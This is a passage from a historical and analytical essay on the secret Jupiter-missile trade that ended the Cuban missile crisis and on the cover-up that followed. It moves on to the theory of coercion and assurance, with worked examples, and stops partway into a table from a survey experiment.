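Between ExComm meetings, Kennedy met with a smaller group in his office to decide what his brother Robert, the attorney general, should tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed that Robert add a point that was not in the letter: there could be no deal over Turkey, but the president was determined to remove the Jupiters and would do so after the crisis.

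Participants later disagreed about how many people had been in the room. Rusk named five, and Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, remembered six. Bundy counted nine, and the historians Burr and Nuti accept that figure in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They list the two Kennedys, Bundy, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, Thompson, Sorensen and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. Johnson was not there, and nobody told him about the trade.

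Bundy recalled that the group agreed "without hesitation" to tell no one else, because even a private assurance might look to some colleagues like the betrayal of an ally. Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it. Rusk wanted the assurance passed on only as information and telephoned Kennedy to stress this, but Dobrynin was already in Kennedy's office.

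### Two accounts of the same conversation

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at about 7:45 p.m. Kennedy described the meeting in *Thirteen Days*, his posthumous 1969 memoir, and Dobrynin reported it to Moscow in a cable that night. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has put the two accounts side by side. Robert Kennedy (1962) gave a third account in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, dated 30 October.

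All three versions include a warning of war, but the warning sounds much harsher in the American ones. In the memoir, Robert Kennedy demands a commitment by the next day and tells Dobrynin that if the Soviet Union did not remove the bases, "we would remove them". He calls this a statement of fact, not an ultimatum, and adds that if the Soviet Union retaliated, there would be dead Russians as well as dead Americans.

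Dobrynin's cable also reports the threat to bomb the bases, but in it Robert Kennedy goes on to predict that the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly respond with the same against us, somewhere in Europe", and that millions would die in the war that followed. Kennedy mentions that some generals are "itching for a fight" and describes the deadline as a request. Dobrynin adds that he had never seen him so upset.

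The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein noticed that this was an odd threat, because someone trying to frighten an opponent into retreating would normally play down the chance of retaliation. Robert Kennedy admitted that an attack would probably lead to disaster for both countries, which made the attack less believable but gave Khrushchev a reason to help the president avoid it. Lebow and Stein think he was looking for cooperation. He may also simply have been exhausted and frightened.

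The accounts also differ on the non-invasion pledge. In the memoir, Robert Kennedy only refers Dobrynin to the president's letter. In the cable, he says that the United States will lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion, and that other countries in the Americas are ready to do the same. The memorandum for Rusk adds a condition, found in neither the cable nor the president's letter, that Cuba must stop its "subversive activities" elsewhere in Latin America.

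The accounts disagree most about Turkey. In the memoir, Dobrynin raises the subject and Robert Kennedy answers that there can be "no quid pro quo" under pressure, and that NATO would have to decide. He adds that the president had long wanted the Jupiters out and that they would be gone "within a short time after this crisis was over".

In Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy replies that if Turkey is the only obstacle, the president sees no insurmountable difficulty. Kennedy says the real problem is discussing it publicly, because a unilateral announcement would tear NATO apart. He adds that the president is ready to agree with Khrushchev on this too, and needs "4-5 months" to remove the bases under NATO's procedures.

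Robert Kennedy's memorandum gives the same period of four or five months. He wrote that, on Rusk's instructions, he had mentioned it as the time in which "these matters could be resolved satisfactorily". Someone then crossed out the sentence by hand.

Dobrynin is the better witness on this point. He wrote within hours for a government that needed to know exactly what the Americans had offered and would soon have discovered a false report. The published memoir is unreliable here because Sorensen edited it. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, he admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit that this was part of the deal" and that he had taken this out. The memoir also gives the misleading impression that the U-2 was shot down before the ExComm decided to answer the first letter, whereas the transcripts show that the news arrived after that decision.

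The memoir's account of the conversation omits the demand for silence. Dobrynin reported that the president could say nothing in public about Turkey, that the remarks were extremely confidential, and that only two or three people in Washington besides the brothers knew of them. The real number was seven. He did not report the warning Bundy remembered, that a Soviet leak would cancel the promise. Either Robert Kennedy left it out, or he put it so politely that Dobrynin heard only a request.

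### The plan that Kennedy kept in reserve

Kennedy may also have prepared for Khrushchev to reject a secret promise. In 1987 Rusk revealed that the president had told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former senior United Nations official who was then at Columbia University. Rusk dictated a statement in which U Thant would propose that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey and the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Cordier was to give it to U Thant only if Washington sent a further signal.

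If the plan had gone ahead, Kennedy could have traded the missiles publicly by accepting a United Nations proposal instead of a Soviet one. The Turks might still have refused, and many allies would have guessed where the idea came from. But agreeing to a request from U Thant would have been easier to defend than giving in to a demand broadcast from Moscow, and neutral governments would probably have welcomed it.

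The main evidence for the plan is Rusk's memory, 25 years later, of a telephone call, and even he could not know whether Kennedy would have sent the signal. The plan does fit with what Kennedy told the ExComm that evening. If people later learned that he could have removed the Soviet missiles by giving up the Jupiters, he said, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

At the afternoon meeting, the ExComm also approved a message asking U Thant to find out urgently whether the Soviet Union would stop work on the missile sites. Kennedy was willing to tell him that the United States would discuss the Turkish question with its allies once the work had stopped. This would have let Kennedy avoid either accepting or rejecting Khrushchev's public offer.

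Kennedy never needed the Cordier statement, because on the morning of 28 October Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to dismantle the missiles and ship them home. Dobrynin's instructions arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast because of a delay at the telegraph station. It is harder to say how far the promise about Turkey changed Khrushchev's mind.

When Dobrynin delivered the reply, Robert Kennedy said he would finally be able to see his children. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* that Kennedy also asked again for strict secrecy about Turkey and said that even Pierre Salinger, the president's press secretary, did not know.

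### The letter that went back

Khrushchev kept Turkey out of his public message but wanted the promise in writing. In a confidential letter of 28 October (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*), he told Kennedy that he understood why the president could not discuss the bases openly. He repeated the period of four to five months and wrote that all his public proposals "took into account the fact that you had agreed" to resolve the Turkish question.

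Dobrynin brought the letter to Robert Kennedy on the evening of 29 October. Robert Kennedy kept it overnight, consulted Rusk and Thompson, and asked Dobrynin the next afternoon to take it back. Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy again wrote different accounts.

Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding and said the president would carry it out within the time he had given. But the brothers would not exchange even confidential letters about it, because nobody could tell when such a letter might surface. Robert Kennedy said that if this letter surfaced, it could do "irreparable harm to my political career".

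Robert Kennedy knew that Moscow might not trust him, and he could offer only his word as a guarantee. He told Dobrynin to ask Rusk or Thompson if he had doubts. He also pointed to an earlier oral promise that the president had kept. After a private Soviet appeal, the president had promised to withdraw some of the roughly 5,000 troops the United States had sent to Thailand in May 1962.

Robert Kennedy gives his own account in the *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (National Security Archive, 1962). He tells Dobrynin that there never could be any deal over the Turkish bases, and Dobrynin says he understands. Kennedy then says he expects to work out a satisfactory resolution with NATO in the next four or five months. When Dobrynin assures him that Moscow never meant to publish the letters, Kennedy replies that Dobrynin had also told him Moscow never meant to put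 missiles in Cuba.

Both accounts give the same number of months, although one records a promise and Robert Kennedy's denies it. Kennedy also had an obvious reason to write a denial on the day he returned a document that contradicted it.

Dobrynin took the letter without waiting for instructions from Moscow because he reasoned that refusing would only weaken the assurances he had just heard. He gave up the chance of a written reply, though the Soviet government still had its own copy of the letter. Robert Kennedy had also told him how much exposure would hurt, which Yarhi-Milo would count as a reason to believe a secret promise.

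### Persuading Turkey and Italy

The Soviet missiles left Cuba within a few weeks, but the Jupiters stayed in place until spring. For roughly five months, Khrushchev had only an oral promise that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Removing the Jupiters was difficult for Kennedy because they were covered by agreements with two allies he had not consulted, and almost everyone who would have to carry out the removal didn't know the reason for it.

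Some of those officials tried to stop the removal. On 9 November, State Department staff gave Rusk a memorandum arguing against removing the Jupiters, or at least for waiting until a "later time". Rusk, who knew about the promise, signed it. Burr and Nuti suggest that signing kept his staff happy and that a short wait was compatible with the deal. McNamara put John McNaughton, his department's chief lawyer, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why.

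The official explanation for removing the Jupiters was modernization. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace them and would be much harder to destroy because they were hard to find. Johnson had sketched this argument during the crisis, when he imagined telling the Turks that they would get "more protection than ever" with less advertising. It was a good argument. In January, American planners agreed to talk about "replacing" the Jupiters and to avoid the word "withdrawal".

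The promise to Dobrynin did not cover the missiles in Italy. But removing the Jupiters from Turkey alone would have looked suspicious, and it would have been hard to call them obsolete in one country while keeping them in another. McNamara raised the subject with the Italian and Turkish defense ministers at a NATO meeting in Paris in mid-December. He soon settled on 1 April 1963 as the date to begin removing the missiles, after Kennedy asked him what was being done about them.

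Italy agreed fairly quickly. Its leaders accepted the military argument but disliked losing a symbol of their importance in NATO. Giulio Andreotti, the defense minister, feared that with an election coming, the right would call the removal a defeat and the left would call it a victory. Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani, who relied on Socialist support, agreed during a visit to Washington in January. He asked that the submarines be based outside Italy and that Italy take part in a proposed NATO nuclear force. The United States also promised to replace its forces' Corporal missiles in Italy with newer Sergeants.

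Many Italians guessed what had happened. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor with no government post, talked to senior politicians in Rome that month and told the American embassy that "almost everyone" suspected an agreement with Moscow, partly because of the April date. President Antonio Segni was annoyed that three months had passed before anyone told his government. When Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara directly about a trade, both denied it. Rusk told American embassies in Europe not to help Kissinger arrange meetings with high officials.

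Turkey was harder to persuade. Its defense minister, İlhami Sancar, told McNamara that the removal would damage morale and leave Turkey in a condition of "aloneness". The United States was replacing missiles on Turkish soil with submarines the Turks could not see. Turkey asked for Turkish crews on the submarines. The United States refused, but it let Turkish and Italian officers help choose targets at NATO headquarters. Files described by the National Security Archive (2023) show that Turkish and Italian diplomats discussed the subject with each other.

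The United States also offered Turkey early delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers. Planners wanted to send fourteen in April 1963 and considered diverting aircraft meant for Taiwan, Denmark, Norway and Greece. Washington told the Turks that the early date depended on progress on the Jupiters. In January Turkey's foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, announced that the missiles would be removed, but he admitted to Hare that the army would make the final decision.

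The Turkish army was unhappy about both the Jupiters and Washington's plan to reduce military aid to Turkey to $120 million. Hare warned that this was the worst possible time for a cut. In the second part of their study, Burr and Nuti describe how the administration reversed the cut. General Robert Wood, who ran the Pentagon's military aid programs, visited Ankara from 10 to 13 March. He could offer equipment up to a level of $150 million but was not to mention any sums. After his visit, an American official reported that the Turkish military would not stall.

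To carry out Kennedy's offer to Khrushchev, Washington therefore had to compensate Turkey with aircraft, aid and a good deal of flattery. The Jupiters had little military value to Washington, but the Turks valued them. Much of the correspondence with Turkey, including the final agreement, is still secret, so nobody outside government knows everything Washington gave in return.

The dismantling went quickly. The US Air Force called it Operation Pot Pie and had orders to make the missiles "unidentifiable". Its leaders knew nothing of the promise. Work began in Italy on 1 April. An Italian who had served with the missiles remembered his colleagues destroying the equipment they had trained on "almost with anger and a certain sadism". On 14 April the Polaris submarine *Sam Houston* arrived at the Turkish port of Izmir, where dignitaries came aboard and newspapers celebrated it. Crews began taking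 down the Turkish Jupiters the next day.

The State Department wanted to avoid comparisons with Cuba. It told its embassies not to help photographers at the bases, but not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks, because too much secrecy would look strange. On 25 April McNamara sent President Kennedy a handwritten note that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday". The missile's removal came just under six months after the meeting with Dobrynin, about four weeks later than Robert Kennedy's longest estimate.

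The public half of the bargain was not fully carried out as agreed. U Thant flew to Havana at the end of October, but Fidel Castro refused to allow inspections, so American ships and aircraft checked the departing missiles at sea. Kennedy ended the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw Soviet bombers from Cuba. But Kennedy had made his pledge not to invade conditional on United Nations verification, and he never gave it in the formal, unconditional form that Khrushchev wanted.

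| What each side gave | Who knew at the time | When it was delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union: removal of its missiles from Cuba | Everyone, from the broadcast of 28 October 1962 | By mid-November 1962 |
| Soviet Union: silence about the promise on Turkey | Nine US officials, Dobrynin and the Soviet leadership | From 28 October 1962 |
| United States: end of the blockade | Everyone | 20 November 1962 |
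| United States: assurance against invading Cuba | Everyone, from Kennedy's letter of 27 October 1962 | Only as a conditional assurance, since Cuba refused inspections |
| United States: removal of the Jupiters from Turkey | The removal was public from January 1963; only the nine officials and the Soviet side knew it was a promise to Moscow | 15 to 24 April 1963 |
| United States: removal of the Jupiters from Italy, which it had not promised to Moscow | The removal was public from January 1963, but its link to Cuba was secret | From 1 April 1963 |
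| United States, to Turkey: Polaris patrols, early F-104G aircraft and restored military aid | Turkish leaders knew the terms but not the promise to Moscow | Submarine visit on 14 April 1963; first aircraft planned for the same month; aid for 1963 and 1964 |

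## Whether the trade ended the Cuban missile crisis, and what secrecy cost

Kennedy kept his promise to remove the Jupiters, but Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw his missiles from Cuba before he heard about it. If fear of an American attack had already persuaded him, he would probably have done so without the trade, and the best-known golden bridge in modern diplomacy mattered less to ending the crisis than its reputation suggests.

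The best Soviet evidence is a set of terse notes that aides took at meetings of the Presidium, the small committee that ran the Communist Party. Translations appear in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962).

### What Khrushchev wanted from one day to the next

On 25 October, two days before Robert Kennedy made his promise, Khrushchev told the Presidium that the missiles might have to leave Cuba. He said this was "not capitulation", because if the Soviet Union fired, the Americans would fire too. In return he wanted a firm pledge that the United States would not attack the island. He thought this would save Cuba for another two or three years, and that the missiles could go back later. A second aide's notes of the meeting, also published by the Wilson Center, add that Khrushchev would let United Nations inspectors check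 the dismantling. Everyone supported him, and neither aide recorded any mention of Turkey.

The idea of including Turkey may have come from Washington. On 23 October two American journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, each met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, at Robert Kennedy's request. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that both had raised the possibility of a trade involving the Jupiter missiles. The columnist Walter Lippmann then suggested one in print. The historian Philip Zelikow, writing in The American Interest, argues that President Kennedy had not authorized the journalists' hints, and that these hints and Lippmann's column probably did much to persuade Khrushchev to demand the Jupiters' removal. Hinting at a concession early may therefore have led Khrushchev to ask for more.

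In American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002), Khrushchev's son Sergei describes how his father's terms changed. He writes that Khrushchev's draft of the 26 October letter included a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Khrushchev crossed out the demand after receiving an intelligence report, based on an American newspaper reporter's remarks, that an invasion would come within two days. The next morning he read that the same reporter no longer expected an invasion, and he decided he had been too hasty in dropping the demand.

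Sergei Khrushchev wrote forty years later and reconstructed whole conversations, so the details may be wrong. But the notes of 27 October, in the Wilson Center's translation, fit his account of the mood. One speaker, probably his father Nikita, doubted that the Americans would bring themselves to attack, then said that if the Soviet Union also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". In the letter sent that day, Moscow asked for a withdrawal only from Turkey.

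| Date | How Khrushchev judged the risk of an American attack | What he wanted for removing the missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 October | Unlikely | A pledge not to attack Cuba |
| 26 October | Within two days, by his son's account | A pledge not to invade Cuba |
| 27 October | Unlikely, but impossible to rule out | The pledge and the removal of American missiles from Turkey |
| 28 October | Possibly hours away | The pledge in public, with the Jupiter promise in private |

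On at least two of these days, Khrushchev was willing to settle without the removal of the Jupiters. He demanded their removal when he felt fairly safe and thought he could get more.

### The order of business on 28 October

The Wilson Center's translation of the notes for 28 October begins with Khrushchev saying that he has ordered a retaliatory strike in case of an attack, and then, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." He next dictates letters to Kennedy and Castro. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy comes up only afterwards, in the notes of a continued session with fewer people present.

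Zelikow concludes that Khrushchev decided to give in because he feared escalation, and that he told his colleagues of the decision before the cable arrived. Zelikow thinks the cable reinforced that decision and made Moscow hurry. He also thinks its main message was Robert Kennedy's warning that war was close, and that the Jupiters were secondary.

The notes don't prove this order of events, because they give no times. An aide could have heard the cable read aloud early in the day but written it down only when the Presidium formally dealt with it. In Sergei Khrushchev's account, Nikita Khrushchev's assistant Oleg Troyanovsky read out Kennedy's public letter and then Dobrynin's cable, and Khrushchev asked him to repeat several passages before announcing any decision.

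According to Sergei, two more alarms followed. Soviet intelligence reported that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock, and the Presidium assumed he would announce an invasion. (American stations were planning to repeat his speech of 22 October.) Then Troyanovsky summarized a message from Castro, who expected an American attack within one to three days and urged the Soviet Union to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

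If Sergei Khrushchev is right about when the cable arrived, his father knew about the Jupiter promise when he decided to retreat. But Sergei doesn't think the promise was decisive. He describes his father reasoning that the Turkish missiles were not what counted and that "Life was more important than prestige." Zelikow disagrees with Sergei about the timing, but both think Khrushchev retreated mainly out of fear of war.

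### Weighing the threat, the pledge and the promise

Khrushchev gave his own explanation on 30 October to Antonín Novotný, the Communist leader of Czechoslovakia. In the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), he says that "we really were on the verge of war". He says he broadcast his answer by radio because other methods might have been too slow, and that he had also worried about the Soviet officers and technicians at the missile sites.

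Khrushchev had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because doing so made his retreat look wiser. Still, his behavior on 28 October supports his account. He could have answered Kennedy's letter with another demand, as he had the day before, but he chose not to spend another day bargaining.

The danger of US air strikes may have been real. On 29 October, Kennedy told the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps that on Saturday night "we had decided" to begin air strikes on Tuesday, and that this might be one reason the Russians gave way. Zelikow takes the remark as evidence that the warning to Dobrynin wasn't a bluff. But Kennedy was talking to officers who didn't know about the Jupiter promise and would have liked to hear that he had been firm. According to Rusk, Kennedy had prepared a way that Saturday night to accept a public trade through the United Nations.

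Every version of Khrushchev's terms included an American pledge not to invade Cuba, and he had chosen it before he was badly frightened. It gave him a reason for withdrawing the missiles that matched his stated reason for sending them. He told Novotný that the missiles were there to protect Cuba, that they had "wrenched" a promise out of the Americans, and that the Soviet Union could hit the United States from its own territory anyway. This was partly salesmanship, but he had made the same argument to the Presidium on 25 October.

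Evidence that the Jupiters mattered as much is harder to find. Khrushchev told Novotný that he had dropped the demand about Turkey because Kennedy would have had to consult NATO and there was no time. The National Security Archive points out that this was misleading, since he already had the secret promise. He had agreed to conceal it, so his account to Novotný can't show whether the promise had influenced him.

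Khrushchev's private letter to Kennedy is better evidence that the trade mattered, because he wrote that his public proposals had taken the agreement on Turkey into account. But he wanted Kennedy to keep the promise, so he had reason to write this even if the promise had made no difference. In memoirs published in 1974 and quoted by the National Security Archive, he called the promise "symbolic" because the rockets "were already obsolete".

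Contrary to Zelikow, the historian Sheldon Stern argues in the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* that the secret agreement on the Jupiters resolved the crisis. He cites the ExComm tapes, on which Kennedy repeatedly predicts that Khrushchev will insist on a deal over Turkey and complains that he may have to order 500 air sorties "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey".

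The tapes are good evidence of what Kennedy was willing to give, but he could only guess what Khrushchev needed, and the Presidium notes suggest he overestimated it. Stern's argument is stronger as an account of Kennedy's restraint, because he had less reason to bomb if he believed he could still trade. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls Kennedy's offer a "hedged promise" and finds that the documents don't settle what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat.

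The threshold formula for a gamble, (R − L) / (V − L), helps explain why the Jupiters might have mattered a great deal on one day and hardly at all on the next. Suppose that keeping the missiles in Cuba is worth 100 to Khrushchev (V) and the worst outcome, losing Cuba, is worth 0 (L). Withdrawing the missiles (R) is worth 30 if he gets only the pledge and 40 if he gets the Jupiters too. He should then refuse the pledge alone only if he thinks his chance of keeping the missiles is above 30 percent, and refuse both together only if he thinks it is above 40 percent. If he put his chances at 35 percent, he would withdraw only if he got both. If his estimate fell below 30 percent the next day, he would withdraw for the pledge alone.

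If the worst outcome is nuclear war, assigned a value of −1,000, the two figures become 93.6 and 94.5 percent. The Jupiters then change Khrushchev's decision only if his estimate of the chance that Kennedy would back down falls between those figures. He would retreat for almost any terms, including the pledge alone, unless he thought Kennedy was nearly certain to back down.

The threat probably made Khrushchev retreat quickly, and the pledge let him justify the retreat. The Jupiter promise was welcome and may have removed a last temptation to bargain, but he would probably have withdrawn without it. Historians can't completely separate the effects of the threat and the promise, because both reached Moscow in the same cable.

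### Whose face the deal saved

Keeping the trade secret mostly protected Kennedy, even though a golden bridge is supposed to protect the side that retreats. He could tell Americans that he had conceded only a promise not to invade Cuba, which he said he didn't want to do, and he could tell NATO that he hadn't traded away an ally's missiles. Khrushchev could publicly cite only that promise, and Kennedy had attached conditions to it.

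The promise could still help Khrushchev with the Presidium, the small group that could remove him from power. Sorensen explained in 1989 that President Kennedy had thought it would be useful for Khrushchev to be able to tell them that the missiles were coming out of Turkey.

The trade didn't protect Khrushchev for long. The Presidium removed him in October 1964, and one of its members, Dmitry Polyansky, prepared a report on his foreign policy mistakes. In an excerpt published by the Wilson Center, Polyansky accuses him of recklessness in sending the missiles and complains that he "portrays his defeat in the Caribbean Crisis as his victory". Polyansky had attended the Presidium's meetings during the crisis, including the session that discussed Dobrynin's report, so he almost certainly knew about the Jupiter trade when he called the outcome a defeat.

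Cuba was probably not the main reason for Khrushchev's fall. *Khrushchev's Downfall and Its Consequences, October 1964* (1964), an American government assessment, gives disputes over economic resources as the likely main cause. Khrushchev's colleagues already wanted to remove him when Polyansky was collecting charges against him. But the secret promise gave Khrushchev no useful defense, and he couldn't answer the charge about Cuba in public without breaking his word to Kennedy.

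Khrushchev also lost standing with his allies. Many Communists, especially in China and Cuba, thought he had surrendered. He cheerfully told Novotný that the world now saw him "as a lamb" and that the pacifist Bertrand Russell was sending him thank-you letters. He also said that imperialism, which the Chinese called a paper tiger, could give you "a nice bite in the backside".

Castro was furious that nobody had consulted him about removing the missiles. The National Security Archive quotes him recalling in 1992 that Cubans felt "great indignation" at having become "some type of game token". The British ambassador in Havana, Herbert Marchant, wrote that Cuba had thought it was fighting in a boxing match, then discovered it was only the prize money. He added that it was better for the Cubans to be humiliated than wiped out, and predicted that the crisis would leave Castro's government more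 secure.

Khrushchev had little patience with Castro's complaints. Before writing to Castro on 30 October, he retold a poem in *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev* (Khrushchev, 1962) about a peasant knocked down by a bear in the forest. A farmhand saves the peasant by killing the bear with an axe, and the peasant scolds him for ruining the bearskin.

Besides the missiles, Moscow then had to take back nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which it had promised to hand over to the Cubans and which Washington didn't know about. Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan spent November in Havana trying to retrieve Soviet weapons while keeping Cuba as an ally. In January 1963 Khrushchev sent Castro a long letter offering aid and an invitation to go hunting and fishing.

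When Castro visited Moscow that spring, Khrushchev accidentally read him a document that mentioned the missiles in Turkey. Castro asked him to read that part again, and Khrushchev only laughed. Castro concluded that the Soviet Union had used Cuba as a bargaining chip, because removing missiles from Turkey did nothing to defend the island, while an American promise to close its naval base there or end the embargo would have helped. Hiding the trade from him had delayed the offense and probably made it worse.

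### How Kennedy and his advisers hid the trade

Kennedy began misleading people within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. He telephoned the three living former presidents, Dwight Eisenhower, Harry Truman and Herbert Hoover. He told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" over Turkey, and told Hoover that the Soviets had returned to their more reasonable position. Eisenhower, who had dealt with Khrushchev himself, asked whether there were other conditions. Kennedy said the only one was the promise not to invade Cuba.

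Adlai Stevenson, who had urged a negotiated swap from the start, suffered most from the cover-up. In December 1962 *The Saturday Evening Post* published an account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, a close friend of Kennedy's. It quoted Rusk saying that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and that "the other fellow just blinked". It also quoted an unnamed official saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

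According to the historian Gregg Herken, whose findings Peter Kornbluh recounts in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), the unnamed official was Kennedy. He had read a draft and written in the line about Munich. He then sent an aide to assure Stevenson that he had never discussed the crisis with Bartlett or any other reporter. Alsop told his editor in 1964 that he had returned the marked draft to Kennedy as a Christmas present and that it had "long since been reduced to ashes". The story therefore depends on Alsop's letters and his family's recollections.

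Bartlett's article condemned Stevenson for wanting a Jupiter trade, but Bartlett was one of the two journalists who had suggested the same trade to Moscow, through Bolshakov, on 23 October.

The article also credited Robert Kennedy with the Trollope ploy of answering only Khrushchev's first letter. Stern argues that this story hid the trade by offering a clever explanation for why Khrushchev had settled for less than he demanded. He concludes from the tapes that the president agreed to try the tactic largely to satisfy his advisers.

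The secret lasted partly because the few Americans who knew about the deal kept denying it after Kennedy's death. Khrushchev wrote in his 1974 memoirs that Kennedy had agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange, but Bundy and Rusk continued to describe this as an informal assurance. In 1988 Bundy wrote, "We denied in every forum that there was any deal," but maintained that the denials were usually true in the narrowest sense.

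Sorensen admitted the following January that he had made cuts to Robert Kennedy's memoir, after Dobrynin complained that it understated the bargain. He defended the cuts by saying that the deal was still secret on the American side when he prepared the book.

### The lesson about firmness

About two weeks after the crisis, staff in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs wrote a study of its lessons without knowing about the trade. They treated the crisis as a "controlled conflict" and credited the American threat of serious military action: "The Soviets saw they were going to face conflict in Cuba and lose." The public learned much the same lesson from the *Saturday Evening Post* article.

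Kornbluh argues that the cover-up hid the real lessons of the crisis, which were about negotiation and compromise. He is right that the official account left out a concession Kennedy thought he might need to avoid a war. But the Pentagon was partly right about the threat, since Khrushchev's fear of an attack probably did more than the Jupiter trade to make him withdraw. The Pentagon study's account of a controlled conflict is harder to defend because, according to Khrushchev's son, part of what frightened his father was that Soviet officers had shot down the U-2 without orders from Moscow.

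Kornbluh's account, which calls the missile swap the bargain "that saved the world from nuclear war", may replace one incomplete lesson with another. If Washington had offered a secret concession without any pressure, Khrushchev might have asked for more, as he did on 27 October when he felt safer. Threats alone would have left him with no concession to report to Novotný.

The false account probably also made compromise more dangerous for later officials to recommend. They had seen what happened to Stevenson but didn't know that Kennedy had taken much of his advice. Even Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, had been outside the small group that knew.

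## Making the offer believable without rewarding threats

Khrushchev shipped his missiles home months before the Americans removed their Jupiter missiles, and he had nothing in writing if Kennedy changed his mind. A government in that position has to guess whether its opponent will be satisfied or will come back with new demands. The government making the offer worries that rewarding an opponent for stopping will teach it, and anyone watching, that threats work. A more generous offer helps reassure the government receiving it but makes this worry worse, because it is also a bigger reward.

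### How much trust a retreat requires

In the earlier example, a government that valued fighting on at 10 would accept a retreat worth 15. This assumed that the opponent would keep its promises. Suppose that retreat is worth 0 to Aldova's president if Brenn breaks its word, because Brenn waits for her soldiers to leave and then takes another island. If she thinks Brenn will keep its promise with probability q, retreat is worth 15q, and she should accept only if

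15q > 10,

so q has to be above two-thirds. In general, if retreat is worth K when the promise is kept and B when it is broken, and fighting is worth F, she should accept if

q > (F − B) / (K − B).

Brenn can lower this figure by improving the offer. If the kept promise is worth 30, Aldova's president needs to be only one-third confident. Brenn can also limit the harm to Aldova if Brenn broke its promise. If a broken promise would still leave Aldova with 5, the figure under the original offer is one-half. But if complying means surrendering weapons that Aldova would need later, a broken promise might leave it at −20, and the president has to be about 86 percent confident.

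Threats affect both sides of the inequality, the confidence the president has in Brenn's promise and the confidence she needs to leave. Suppose she is 70 percent confident, so she plans to leave. Brenn sends more warships to hurry her, which cuts the value of fighting to 6 and the required confidence to 40 percent. If she concludes from the new ships that Brenn wants all of Aldova's islands, and her confidence drops to 35 percent, she will stay and fight because she no longer meets even the lower requirement.

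### Why a stronger threat can weaken a promise

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this problem the assurance dilemma. Strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time, and Pauly thinks this is often because the target expects punishment whether or not it complies.

In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly gives a simple example from computer crime. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Nobody could doubt the threat, since the files were already locked. Yet after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Many of the others suspected, correctly, that the hackers would make little effort to restore their files even if paid.

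Governments can make the same mistake unintentionally. They may attach a single punishment to several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. Governments may also lose control of allies or legislators who can carry out the punishment themselves. A target may also fear that complying will incriminate it, if it has to admit to weapons its opponent didn't know about.

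Sometimes the side making the offer fails to stop its own attack in time. In May 1940, a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city gave in, but his order calling off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers attacked anyway.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) gives a different reason why weak states refuse demands from strong ones. A state that yields may look like an easy target, so it has a reason to resist even when it expects to lose. The challenger can compensate it by demanding less or adding a side payment. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much yielding would hurt the target's reputation, so they offer too little. His example is the Soviet Union's 1939 demand for Finnish territory near Leningrad. The Soviet Union offered a larger area of its own land in return, but Finland refused,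 and the Soviet Union invaded.

In Pauly's account, a state resists a threat because it expects to be punished even if it complies, while in Sechser's it hopes that resisting will deter later challenges. A side payment may satisfy a government worried about its reputation, but it is unlikely to persuade one that expects to be punished anyway and lose the payment too.

### Testing the effect of power

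In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether power strengthens threats and weakens promises. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the scenario explained that this meant provocations against nearby American forces.

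The researchers randomly varied two facts. In half the stories, China had military superiority in the region, and in the other half the United States did. Respondents also read that China had divided another island chain with Vietnam in 2020, and had since either respected that deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States complied. Finally, they chose a response on a four-point scale of willingness to resist, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the average changes after adjusting for respondents' backgrounds.

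| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Willingness to resist |
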